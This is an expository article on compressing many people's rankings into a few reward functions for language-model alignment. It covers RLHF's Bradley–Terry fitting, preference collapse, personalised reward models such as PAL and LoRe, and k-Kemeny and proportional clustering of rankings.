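# Compressing many human preference rankings into a small set of reward functions

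## From people's rankings to a reward function

Developers usually finish training a large language model by using human judgments of its answers. People compare possible responses to the same prompt, and a statistical procedure turns their comparisons into a reward function, which assigns a score to each response to a prompt. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually use one reward function for everybody, but people often disagree about what makes a good answer, and one function cannot represent all their views. Some researchers therefore look for a small set of reward functions, or of rankings of responses, that together represent a large population. Much of their theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision.

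### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later papers treat as the reference point. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 on written examples of good answers, then took three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Labellers see a prompt with several responses from the model and rank them, or pick the better of two. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the data for this step covered some 33,000 prompts.
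2. **Fit a reward model.** A neural network learns to predict the labellers' choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The network is the reward model; the scoring rule that it computes is the reward function.
3. **Train the policy.** A policy is a language model seen as a rule for producing responses: for each prompt, it gives every possible response a probability. The training algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

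Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. He describes its main contribution as style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and reasonable people can differ on these.

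The second step needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of response a to a given prompt. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means finding the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

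The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to longer rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response:

The Plackett–Luce model uses a reward function r to give the probability that a person ranks option a above b and b above c:

P(a ≻ b ≻ c) = exp r(a) / [exp r(a) + exp r(b) + exp r(c)] × exp r(b) / [exp r(b) + exp r(c)].

The first factor is the probability of choosing a from all three options, and the second is the probability of choosing b from the remaining two.

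With two responses, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Developers often skip the longer formula and break each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons.

### What a single reward function does with a split vote

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a to b and the other 40 prefer b to a, so the vote share for a is 0.6. Bradley–Terry reproduces that share exactly when a's score exceeds b's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The same gap also describes a population without factions, in which everyone finds the two responses nearly equal and picks a six times out of ten. We can't tell the two populations apart from their scores, and in both cases the reward function ranks a above b for every user.

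As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the standard approach to fitting a reward model treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This is harmless where evaluators largely agree, and the method has a good record on such tasks. Where they disagree, fitting the reward model is in effect holding an election. According to the survey, the voting rule is Borda's, because a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores orders responses by the average share of people who prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, which is its Borda score. A broadly acceptable answer therefore tends to beat one that some people love and others reject. A developer might want that compromise, but it results from the choice of loss function, which few developers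 would describe as picking a voting rule.

The 40 people's preferences may be lost even earlier, when the dataset is built. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical datasets reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to one majority label. Training then treats a 60–40 split the same as a unanimous vote.

A policy trained only to maximise expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however narrow the margin. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 51–49 split in preferences, where the model produces the majority's choice every time. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences.

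Developers do not in fact maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before the third step. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

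In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a response, π is the trained policy and π_ref is the reference model. For two responses a and b, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of a against b by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). In the 60/40 case, that factor is 1.5^(1/β). The table gives the resulting share of a among outputs that are either a or b.

| Reference model's odds, a : b | β | Share of a after training |
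|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 1 | 60% |
| 50 : 50 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 50 : 50 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 99 : 1 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 1 : 99 | 1 | 1.5% |

With a balanced reference model and β = 1, the policy matches the vote. A weaker penalty turns a 60% vote share into a probability of nearly 100%. A lopsided reference model can also make the policy strongly favor one response, even at β = 1, and in the last row the majority's preferred response gets almost no probability.

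Xiao and colleagues emphasize the reference model's influence most, because it persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They sampled pairs of responses from the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probability of one response against the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's probabilities were spread more evenly. They are unsure of the cause but suspect differences in response length, since each additional word or word fragment lowers a response's probability.

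Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety in the outputs, restricted in practice to text that is reasonably likely under the reference model. By their own measure, it reduced the distance between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This is a real improvement, though both models are fairly small. But because the remedy brings the policy closer to the reward model, it helps only to the extent that one set of scores can reproduce the vote shares for all pairs at once, and often none can.

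### Pluralistic alignment and the compression problem

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines pluralistic alignment as the attempt to build AI systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. It criticizes current methods for fitting an average preference and discarding human variation as noise. The paper distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one answers faithfully from a specified perspective, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If people split 60–40 between two defensible answers, a and b, the first model presents both, the second gives b when a user asks for the minority's view, and the third gives a in about 60% of its runs.

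Later papers, including *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), keep the same division. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the distributional aim as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), meaning that the model should give answer y to question x about as often as people in reference group g do. Somebody has to choose the group, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that matching frequencies also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

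A system with several reward functions could represent the different views that all three forms need, for instance by sampling among the functions or letting them vote. A separate function for each person would preserve every view, but this is infeasible for millions of people. The problem is then to determine how few functions are enough and which ones to use.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize this question in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*. There are n people and m candidates. A candidate is an item that people rank, here usually one possible response to a prompt. Each person ranks all m candidates from best to worst without ties, and the n rankings together form the profile. Given a number k no larger than n, the task is to produce k output rankings that represent the profile.

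When k = n, the problem is trivial because the output can copy the input. When k = 1, it becomes rank aggregation, the old problem of finding one collective ranking. Between these extremes, some information must be lost, and the difficulty is deciding which features of the profile to preserve. With k = 5, three output rankings can place a above b and two can place b above a, which preserves the 60/40 split exactly. With k = 2, the only options are an even split or a unanimous one. The same problem arises outside language models, for example when a population ranks policy proposals and a committee has only k seats.

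The output rankings need not appear in the profile. A new ranking can combine features that many people share even if no one holds that exact combination, and allowing new rankings makes some guarantees possible that would otherwise fail. The output may also contain the same ranking more than once. Halpern and colleagues compare the k rankings to the members of a representative body, where two members may well think alike. If the entire population shares one ranking, a representative output consists of k copies of it. Since every output ranking counts equally, repetition is also the only way to give a common view more weight than a rare one.

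### Treating a reward function as a ranking

The problem is about rankings, but training a language model requires reward functions. Sorting the responses to a prompt by score turns a reward function without ties into a ranking. When the penalty is weak, this ranking also determines most of what the trained policy does. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the policy's choice between two responses that the reference model can produce depends only on which has the higher score. This is one reason Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues judge their reward functions only by how they order responses. They describe this as a tractable stand-in, because with a stronger penalty the output also depends on the size of the score gap and on the reference model.

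A ranking does not record strength of preference. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as scores of 90, 2 and 1. A person who finds the last response slightly dull and a person who finds it offensive may submit identical rankings, and no method that uses only rankings can distinguish them. A Bradley–Terry score does not reliably measure strength of preference either. In the 60/40 example, the gap of 0.41 reflected how many people preferred a, and it would have been the same however strongly they felt. Ranking compression instead represents the number of supporters by the number of output rankings that place a above b.

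Converting the k output rankings back into k reward functions that a network can learn is harder, because a ranking covers only m particular responses and a reward function must also score responses that nobody has yet compared. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* leaves this step open. It also acknowledges that annotators often supply only a few pairwise comparisons, which makes it difficult to infer a complete ranking.

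### A profile of four people

A small example from the same paper helps compare different ideas of good representation. Four people (n = 4) rank three responses (m = 3), numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the task is to reduce their rankings to two (k = 2).

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Three of the four people prefer 1 to 2, and three prefer 2 to 3, but they split two against two on 1 and 3. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this pattern, because scores that matched the first two majorities would predict a still larger majority for 1 over 3. With equally many comparisons for each pair, the best fit spaces the three scores about 0.34 apart. It predicts that 58% prefer 1 to 2 and 58% prefer 2 to 3, when the true share is 75% for both, and that 67% prefer 1 to 3, when the true share is 50%. The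 scores rank the responses (1,2,3), which matches A and B but reverses the preference for 3 over 1 held by C and D, who are half the population.

With k = 2, each output ranking has to represent two people. A and B agree completely, so one ranking can represent both. C and D agree only that 3 belongs above 1, so any ranking that fully matches one of them contradicts the other on two of the three pairs of responses. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, which gives 21 possible outputs of two rankings if the same ranking can be used twice, few enough to check by hand.

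## What a separate reward model for each person would cost

The four people in this example could each keep their own reward function, without any compression. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern and colleagues reject this option for millions or billions of people because it would take too much computation, and their case for compressing rankings depends heavily on that judgment. They are clearly right if every person gets a complete neural network. The judgment is much weaker if people share one network and each has only a short list of numbers of their own, as in most recent personalised reward models.

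### Complete copies and short vectors

Training a complete reward model for each person first requires a lot of data from that person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, put the usual requirement at thousands of comparisons per user. At a minute each, even one thousand would take a person nearly 17 hours. The developer must then train a reward model for each person, and also a policy for each person if every reward function needs its own. Separate models are also harder to serve, because the server has to load a different network for each user instead of answering many users at once with one set of weights in memory.

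A reward model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, takes up 16 GB. Separate models for a million people would take up 16 petabytes, while a set of eight would take up 128 GB and fit on a laptop's drive. Storing a policy of the same size for each reward model would double both figures.

The personal part of a reward model can be far smaller than this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, train a network of 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen model, meaning one whose own parameters stay fixed. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a frozen reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers, so a final layer that computes one score from them needs 4,096 weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, get good results with 32 numbers per user. The table shows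 the storage if each person had a component of one of these sizes. (All users share the network of Chen and colleagues; it appears here only as a realistic size for a small add-on.)

| Stored for each person | Size | Eight people | A million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 128 GB | 16 PB |
| Small network, 6.3 million parameters | 12.6 MB | 101 MB | 12.6 TB |
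| Final layer, 4,096 weights | 8.2 KB | 66 KB | 8.2 GB |
| User vector, 32 numbers | 64 bytes | 512 bytes | 64 MB |

The last three rows also require one shared copy of the large model. At 64 bytes each, vectors for eight billion people would take 512 GB, as much as 32 full copies of the model. Storage therefore doesn't limit us to a handful of reward functions. The more important questions are whether such a short vector can capture a person's preferences and how many comparisons it takes to find the right vector.

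### Prototypes and inferred vectors

PAL builds on the ideal point model from 1950s psychology, which assumes that each person has an ideal in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

1. A frozen model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A small network f maps embeddings into a space where distance should reflect how similar people find two responses.
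3. Training finds K reference points p₁, …, p_K, called prototypes.
4. Each user i has K weights, none negative, that sum to one. The user's ideal point is the weighted average u_i = w_i1·p₁ + … + w_iK·p_K.
5. A response earns a higher reward the closer its mapped embedding lies to f(u_i). The difference between two rewards gives a probability of preference, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Training fits the network, the prototypes and all the weights together on everyone's comparisons. For a new user, only the K weights change. In a second version, PAL-B, the user's position also depends on the prompt. If each user put all their weight on one prototype, PAL would reduce to a mixture model, in which each person belongs to one of K hidden groups.

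Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on summaries of Reddit posts. Most of the labellers preferred longer summaries and the rest preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons per new user, PAL-B predicted 91.6% of new users' choices. A personalised version of direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 91% for users in its training data but only 55% for new ones. The test was very easy, though, because there were only two kinds of user and one visible feature separated them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL cannot serve a new user whose preferences lie outside the region that the prototypes span.

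In a simplified linear version, the number of comparisons needed per user provably grows with the number of prototypes K, not with the length D of the embedding. For people already in the training data, this result requires on the order of D² users, or about 17 million at D = 4,096. The theorem therefore helps explain why sharing works but does not predict much about datasets with a thousand or so participants.

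Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid fitting anything for a new user. A shared network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's past comparisons as input and outputs a normal distribution over possible user vectors z. The system draws a z from this distribution and joins it to the embedding of a new response, and a second network turns the two into a score. Training maximises

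E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the scores predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty, again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, that keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a fixed distribution p. A wider q means more uncertainty about the user, and the developer can use this width to select informative questions. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions this way halved the number needed in simulated control tasks.

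In the main language test by Poddar and colleagues, one synthetic user always chose the more helpful response and another always chose the more honest one. Their reward model, built on GPT-2, predicted 75% of these choices, while a single Bradley–Terry reward predicted 50%. With four such users, the figures were 61% and 53%. The single reward had little chance of doing well because they had removed most of the comparisons on which the users agreed. An unfamiliar kind of person would be harder for their method to handle, but these tests involve only a few types of user, all represented in the encoder's training data.

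### Weighted sums of shared reward functions

Three groups proposed nearly the same design at about the same time in 2025. They write the reward of user i as

r_i(x, y) = w_i1·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_iB·φ_B(x, y).

All users share the basis functions φ₁, …, φ_B, but each user has their own weights. Suppose φ₁ favors detail and φ₂ favors brevity. Response a scores 2 on φ₁ and 0 on φ₂, and response b scores 0 and 1. For a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is 1.6 for response a and 0.2 for response b. For a user with the weights swapped, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, so that user prefers b. In practice, training finds the functions that best predict the pooled comparisons, along with a set of weights for each person, so nobody chooses the functions in advance.

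Once the functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is a small logistic regression that standard software solves reliably. Learning the functions and weights together is harder. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the result varied a good deal with the random starting point, so they first factor the table of users' answers by a standard matrix method and then refine the result. For a new user, they choose each question where predictions from the still-plausible weights differ most, and they need 10 to 20 questions. They report that, in tests with real users, the adapted answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

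Barreto and colleagues tested the design on a larger scale with synthetic users. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary reward model was no better than not adapting at all, so the shared features apparently have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance, though these are 2024 models and current ones may well do better. The test favors the design because the synthetic users score responses by a weighted sum, as the design assumes.

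Bose and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it involves many real people. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated responses from 21 language models. After dropping people with fewer than six conversations, they trained on 643 participants and treated another 643 as new users, with about four comparisons per person to learn from.

| Method | Accuracy, users in the training data | Accuracy, new users |
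|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Single Bradley–Terry reward | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe (weighted sum of basis functions) | 71.0% | 71.0% |

For new users, both PAL and variational preference learning did slightly worse than a single reward for everybody, so their strong results on synthetic users evidently do not carry over easily. LoRe's ten-point gain is the best evidence that individual rewards can work with very little data per person, but Bose and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so another group should check the result. On Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons from each of 20 new workers, LoRe beat the single reward by 2 to 6 points, depending on the amount of training data.

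Four comparisons are also too few to determine a person's weights precisely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing methods of this type for estimating each new user's weights in isolation and giving a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

### Basis functions and representative rewards

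It is tempting to treat B basis functions as the small set of reward functions that ranking compression aims for, but the two can be very different. The four-person profile illustrates this. Two basis functions are enough to reproduce all four rankings exactly:

| Function or person | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | (1,3,2) |
| φ₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | (3,2,1) |
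| A and B: −φ₂ | 0 | −1 | −2 | (1,2,3) |
| C: −φ₁ | −2 | 0 | −1 | (2,3,1) |
| D: φ₁ + φ₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 | (3,1,2) |

None of the four people has the same ranking as φ₁ or φ₂. Both functions place 3 above 2, so giving each function one vote would select 3, although three of the four people prefer 2. The pair is a perfect compact code for individual preferences, but it would represent the group poorly on this question.

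The choice of basis is also partly arbitrary. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a developer can mix the basis functions by any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the users' weights and get exactly the same predictions. An individual basis function therefore may not mean anything on its own. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to make such models easier to interpret by separating what users have in common from how they differ.

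Bose and colleagues restrict the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out the example above and makes the basis functions more like reward functions a person could have. But the weights still describe a mixture within one person, while the weights on a set of representative rewards describe shares of a population. Suppose 60% of people hold φ₁ and 40% hold φ₂. The two groups disagree wherever φ₁ and φ₂ give different rankings. If every person instead combines the functions with weights 0.6 and 0.4, everyone agrees, although the average weights are the same in both cases.

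### The costs that remain

Comparisons are still a cost. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m raters who each give n comparisons, and m large, the bound is roughly proportional to

√((V_within/n + V_between)/m),

where V_within is the variation in error from one comparison to the next for the same rater, and V_between is the variation between raters. More comparisons from the same people shrink only the first term. More people shrink both, so for a fixed total the bound favors one comparison from each of many raters. Such a dataset would contain almost no information about any individual's weights, however. In practice a developer needs a broad group of raters to learn the shared functions, and then perhaps 10 to 50 answers from each person who wants a personal reward.

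A reward function only scores existing responses, so each person's reward model also needs a method for producing personal answers. One method is to generate several responses and return the highest-scoring one. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses per prompt, and the advantage over a non-personal reward grew with the number of responses. This method doesn't require retraining a policy, but generating 40 responses takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one.

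Bose and colleagues point to earlier work in which B trained policies, one per basis function, can serve any weighting. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a penalty. If π_j is the best policy for φ_j, and a user's weights sum to one, then

π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_B(y | x)^w_B ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Bφ_B(x, y))/β),

and the right-hand side is the best policy for that user. The number of policies depends on B and not on the number of users. The system must run all B policies for every answer, though, and because language models produce text piece by piece, it can only approximate the formula for whole responses.

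A third option is to train one policy that takes the user vector as an input. Poddar and colleagues trained such policies for simulated control tasks, but in their language experiments they trained only the reward model.

A million complete models would therefore take too much computation, but a million personal rewards could be feasible if they share nearly all their parameters. The developer would still have to collect several answers from each user and do some extra work for each response.

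### Other reasons to prefer a small set

For private conversations, the case for personalisation is strong. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split between a and b, a model that always gives a provides 60% of people with the answer they prefer. Sampling the answers in proportion to their support lowers that to 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that matches its answer to each person's preference raises it to 100%. Barreto and colleagues make the same argument with a 51–49 split.

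Information about a user's preferences is often unavailable. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that a small subset of evaluators provides the feedback, and that the reward must generalise from them to a much broader population. For a user with no history, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the known users' weights, which again gives that person a compromise reward. A small representative set could offer the same person several distinct answers immediately. Some outputs, such as a public statement or a shared policy recommendation, also have no individual user to adapt to.

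A more serious worry is that separate reward models could create echo chambers. A reward function fitted to a person's past choices gives higher scores to what that person already likes. On political or religious questions, the model could keep confirming the user's opinions, and two users might come to rely on quite different accounts of the same events. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the limits of personalisation, combines a taxonomy of risks with a policy framework for models trained on personalised feedback.

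It is hard to judge how large this danger is, because the experiments described above measure predicted choices or preferences between single answers, not changes in people's opinions over months. Many of the preferences concern length or tone, and confirming those does little harm. Barreto and colleagues also suggest adding handcrafted features for safety and factuality, and a developer could give these the same fixed weights for every user.

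Using a small number of reward functions does not prevent echo chambers by itself either. If a system assigns each user to the closest of eight functions, it may create eight large echo chambers. Users see other views only if the system shows them several answers or picks an answer by a vote across the functions.

A small set of reward functions is easier to audit. A developer can test eight functions one by one and publish the results, but nobody can do this for a million user vectors. Bose and colleagues' design allows a partial substitute because it restricts each user's reward to a weighted average of the basis functions. If every basis function scores a safe response above a harmful one, every user's reward does too. Designs that allow negative weights, such as those of Barreto and Shenfeld, lose this guarantee. In the four-person example, both basis functions rank 3 above 2, but the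 rewards for three of the four users rank 2 above 3.

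## Clustering rankings around k central ones

The most familiar way for a developer to choose a few reward functions is clustering, which sorts people into k groups with similar rankings and represents each group by one central ranking. Clustering requires a measure of how far apart two rankings are.

### Swap distance and the k-Kemeny objective

The usual measure is swap distance, also called Kendall's tau distance, which is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings order differently. It equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other. With m candidates, it ranges from 0 for identical rankings to m(m−1)/2 for a ranking and its reverse. In the four-person profile, the three different rankings (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2) are each at distance 2 from the other two, out of a maximum of 3.

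Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, define the k-Kemeny problem as finding k rankings λ₁, …, λ_k that minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ swap(πᵢ, λⱼ),

where πᵢ is the ranking of person i. Each person adds the distance to the nearest of the k central rankings. With k = 1, the solution is the Kemeny ranking, a standard answer to the problem of rank aggregation.

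The table shows the distance from each of the four people to the nearest central ranking, for several outputs with k = 2.

| Output | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3), (2,3,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,2,3), (3,1,2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1,2,3), (3,2,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2,1,3), (1,3,2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

No output has a total below 2, because two of the three different rankings must share a centre. Those two rankings are 2 apart, so their distances to that centre add up to at least 2. The first two outputs put the whole error on one person and the third splits it between C and D, but all three have the same total.

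The usual heuristic carries over from k-means, the standard method for clustering points in space:

1. Start with k central rankings, for example chosen at random.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Replace each centre with the Kemeny ranking of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose we start with (2,1,3) and (3,1,2), which have a total of 3. A, B and C are closest to the first centre and D to the second. The Kemeny ranking of A, B and C is (1,2,3), so the new centres are (1,2,3) and (3,1,2), and the total falls to 2. Neither step can increase the total, so the procedure eventually stops, but it may stop before reaching the minimum. If we start with the last output in the table, A and B are equally close to both centres, so the procedure might assign A to the first and B to the second. Each centre is then a best centre for its group,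 and the procedure stops at twice the minimum total. Running it from many starting points reduces this risk.

### Why the best centres are hard to find

Step 3 is itself NP-hard, even for four voters, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidates grows. The difficulty comes from cycles in the majority preferences. Placing a above b adds one to the total for every person who prefers b to a, so the ideal ranking would follow the majority on every pair. If the majorities are consistent with one another, we can find this ranking by sorting. But if B leaves the four-person profile, two of the remaining three people prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so every ranking goes against at least one majority. With many candidates, such cycles overlap, and we have to find which majorities to overrule to keep the total as small as possible.

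The hardness of finding a single centre is less of a problem for language models, because a computer can try every possible ranking of a small set of responses. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, and eight have 40,320. Choosing several centres together is harder, since there are about 9 × 10²⁰ ways to pick five different rankings out of 40,320.

Faliszewski and colleagues therefore choose centres only from the rankings in the profile. This at most doubles the minimum total distance. Replacing each of the best centres with the closest ranking in its group moves it no further than any member's original distance to it, so no member's distance more than doubles. The restricted problem is still NP-hard, but it is a case of k-median, a well-studied problem about where to place facilities. An existing k-median algorithm guarantees a total within 2.7 times the optimum, which gives a factor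 of 5.4 for k-Kemeny. That algorithm is difficult to implement, so their experiments use local search, which replaces one centre at a time as long as the total falls. Local search guarantees only a factor of 10.

Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* that grouping people can be hard even when each group's centre is easy to find. One of their cases is single-peaked preferences, where the candidates lie on a line, such as from the shortest answer to the longest, and each person likes an answer less the further it lies from their favorite in either direction. Majorities then form no cycles, so the problem is easy for k = 1, but it is NP-complete for k = 2. In the proof, the candidates come in pairs, and people agree on the order of the pairs but differ on the order within them. Each ranking can therefore be written as a string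 of zeros and ones, and splitting such strings into two groups with as little disagreement within each group as possible is known to be hard.

Single-crossing preferences are an exception. The people can be lined up so that, for every pair of candidates, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. Swap distances add up along this line, so some best division makes each group a consecutive stretch of people, and a fast algorithm can find it.

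### What k-Kemeny scores measure

The minimum totals also describe how a population disagrees. Write κ_k for the minimum with k centres. In the four-person profile, κ₁ = 4, κ₂ = 2 and κ₃ = 0. The 2023 paper defines polarization as

2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (n · m(m−1)/2).

Polarization equals 1 when half the people hold one ranking and half hold its reverse, because every person's ranking then matches one of two centres exactly. It equals 0 when everyone agrees, and 1/3 in the four-person profile. If every ranking of eight candidates is equally common, polarization is only 0.23, although people disagree as much on each pair as in the fully polarized case. The paper's diversity index sums κ_k/k over all k and divides the total by n · m(m−1)/2. It is high when people remain far from the nearest centre even with many centres.

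Faliszewski and colleagues computed the indices for 292 artificial elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters. The correlation between each index and an election's distance from the corresponding extreme case was stronger than −0.9. The 2025 paper compared types of preference in a similar way, and single-peaked and single-crossing preferences were among the least diverse. If people differ mainly along one dimension, such as the answer length they prefer, a few reward functions should therefore represent them fairly well.

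A developer could plot κ_k for a sample of annotators to see how much each extra reward function helps, but the plot doesn't determine how many to use. Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues acknowledge in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) that there is no clear way to choose the number of clusters.

### Group size and the 90/10 example

Suppose 90 people hold ranking A, 10 hold ranking B, and k = 10. Each output ranking should represent ten people, so a proportional output has nine copies of A and one of B. But every output that contains both A and B has a total distance of zero. One copy of A and nine of B therefore scores as well as the proportional output, and so does one copy of each plus eight rankings that nobody holds. If each of the ten rankings later counts as one vote on the model's answers, B could get 90% of the votes even though only 10% of people hold it.

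Choosing centres by total distance can also give the wrong ones. Suppose six people rank four responses and k = 3, so two people should be enough to deserve an output ranking.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | (1,2,3,4) |
| 2 | (2,1,3,4) |
| 1 | (4,3,2,1) |
| 1 | (1,4,3,2) |

The minimum total is 2, and to reach it we must give each of the last two people their own ranking and make the other four share one, for example (1,2,3,4). If we include the rankings of both pairs instead, the last two people have only one centre left, and the total is at least 3. The objective favours the two isolated people because making them share a centre adds more to the total than making the two pairs share one. This is a ranking version of an example in *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019). The paper also describes a city where minimising total distance to public parks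 means building two parks in a spread-out suburb and one for two dense urban centres to share, although all three areas have equal populations.

A natural fix is to weight each central ranking by its group's share of the population. Halpern and colleagues note in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* that clusters of different sizes suggest this weighting. In the 90/10 example, A would get weight 0.9 and B 0.1, which solves the problem completely.

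Weighting the centres does not help if the centres are wrong. In the six-person example, (1,2,3,4) would get a weight of 4/6 and the other two centres 1/6 each. Three of the six people prefer 1 to 2, but rankings that place 1 above 2 would have 5/6 of the weight. An even split would become a large majority because the weights are set after the centres are chosen.

Assigning each person to one centre causes further errors. In the four-person profile with centres (1,2,3) and (2,3,1), D is equally far from both, so the weights are either 3/4 and 1/4 or 1/2 and 1/2, depending on which centre D is arbitrarily assigned to. Both centres also place 2 above 3, so no weights can represent D's preference for 3 over 2. Mixture models, which give each person a probability of belonging to each group, avoid the arbitrary choice but not the second problem.

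Some uses also need k equal votes, as on a committee with k seats. The developer must then turn the weights into whole numbers of copies of each centre, and each extra copy fills a seat that a different centre could have had. It seems better to consider group sizes when choosing the rankings.

### Proportional clustering

Chen, Fain and colleagues treat any n/k of the n people as entitled to one of the k centres. The output is unfair to such a group if some other possible centre is closer to every member than any chosen centre is. A clustering is proportional if it is unfair to no such group. In the six-person example, the output that minimises the clustering objective fails this test, because both people with ranking (2,1,3,4) are closer to that ranking than to any chosen centre.

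A proportional clustering does not always exist. In one counterexample, two trios of people are very far apart and k = 3, so one trio gets only one centre. That trio's preferences over centres form a cycle, and wherever the centre goes, two of the three people could halve their distance by switching to another centre. The paper therefore relaxes the requirement so that no entitled group may have an alternative centre that is more than ρ times closer for every member. The counterexample shows that no method can guarantee a ρ below 2 in every metric space.

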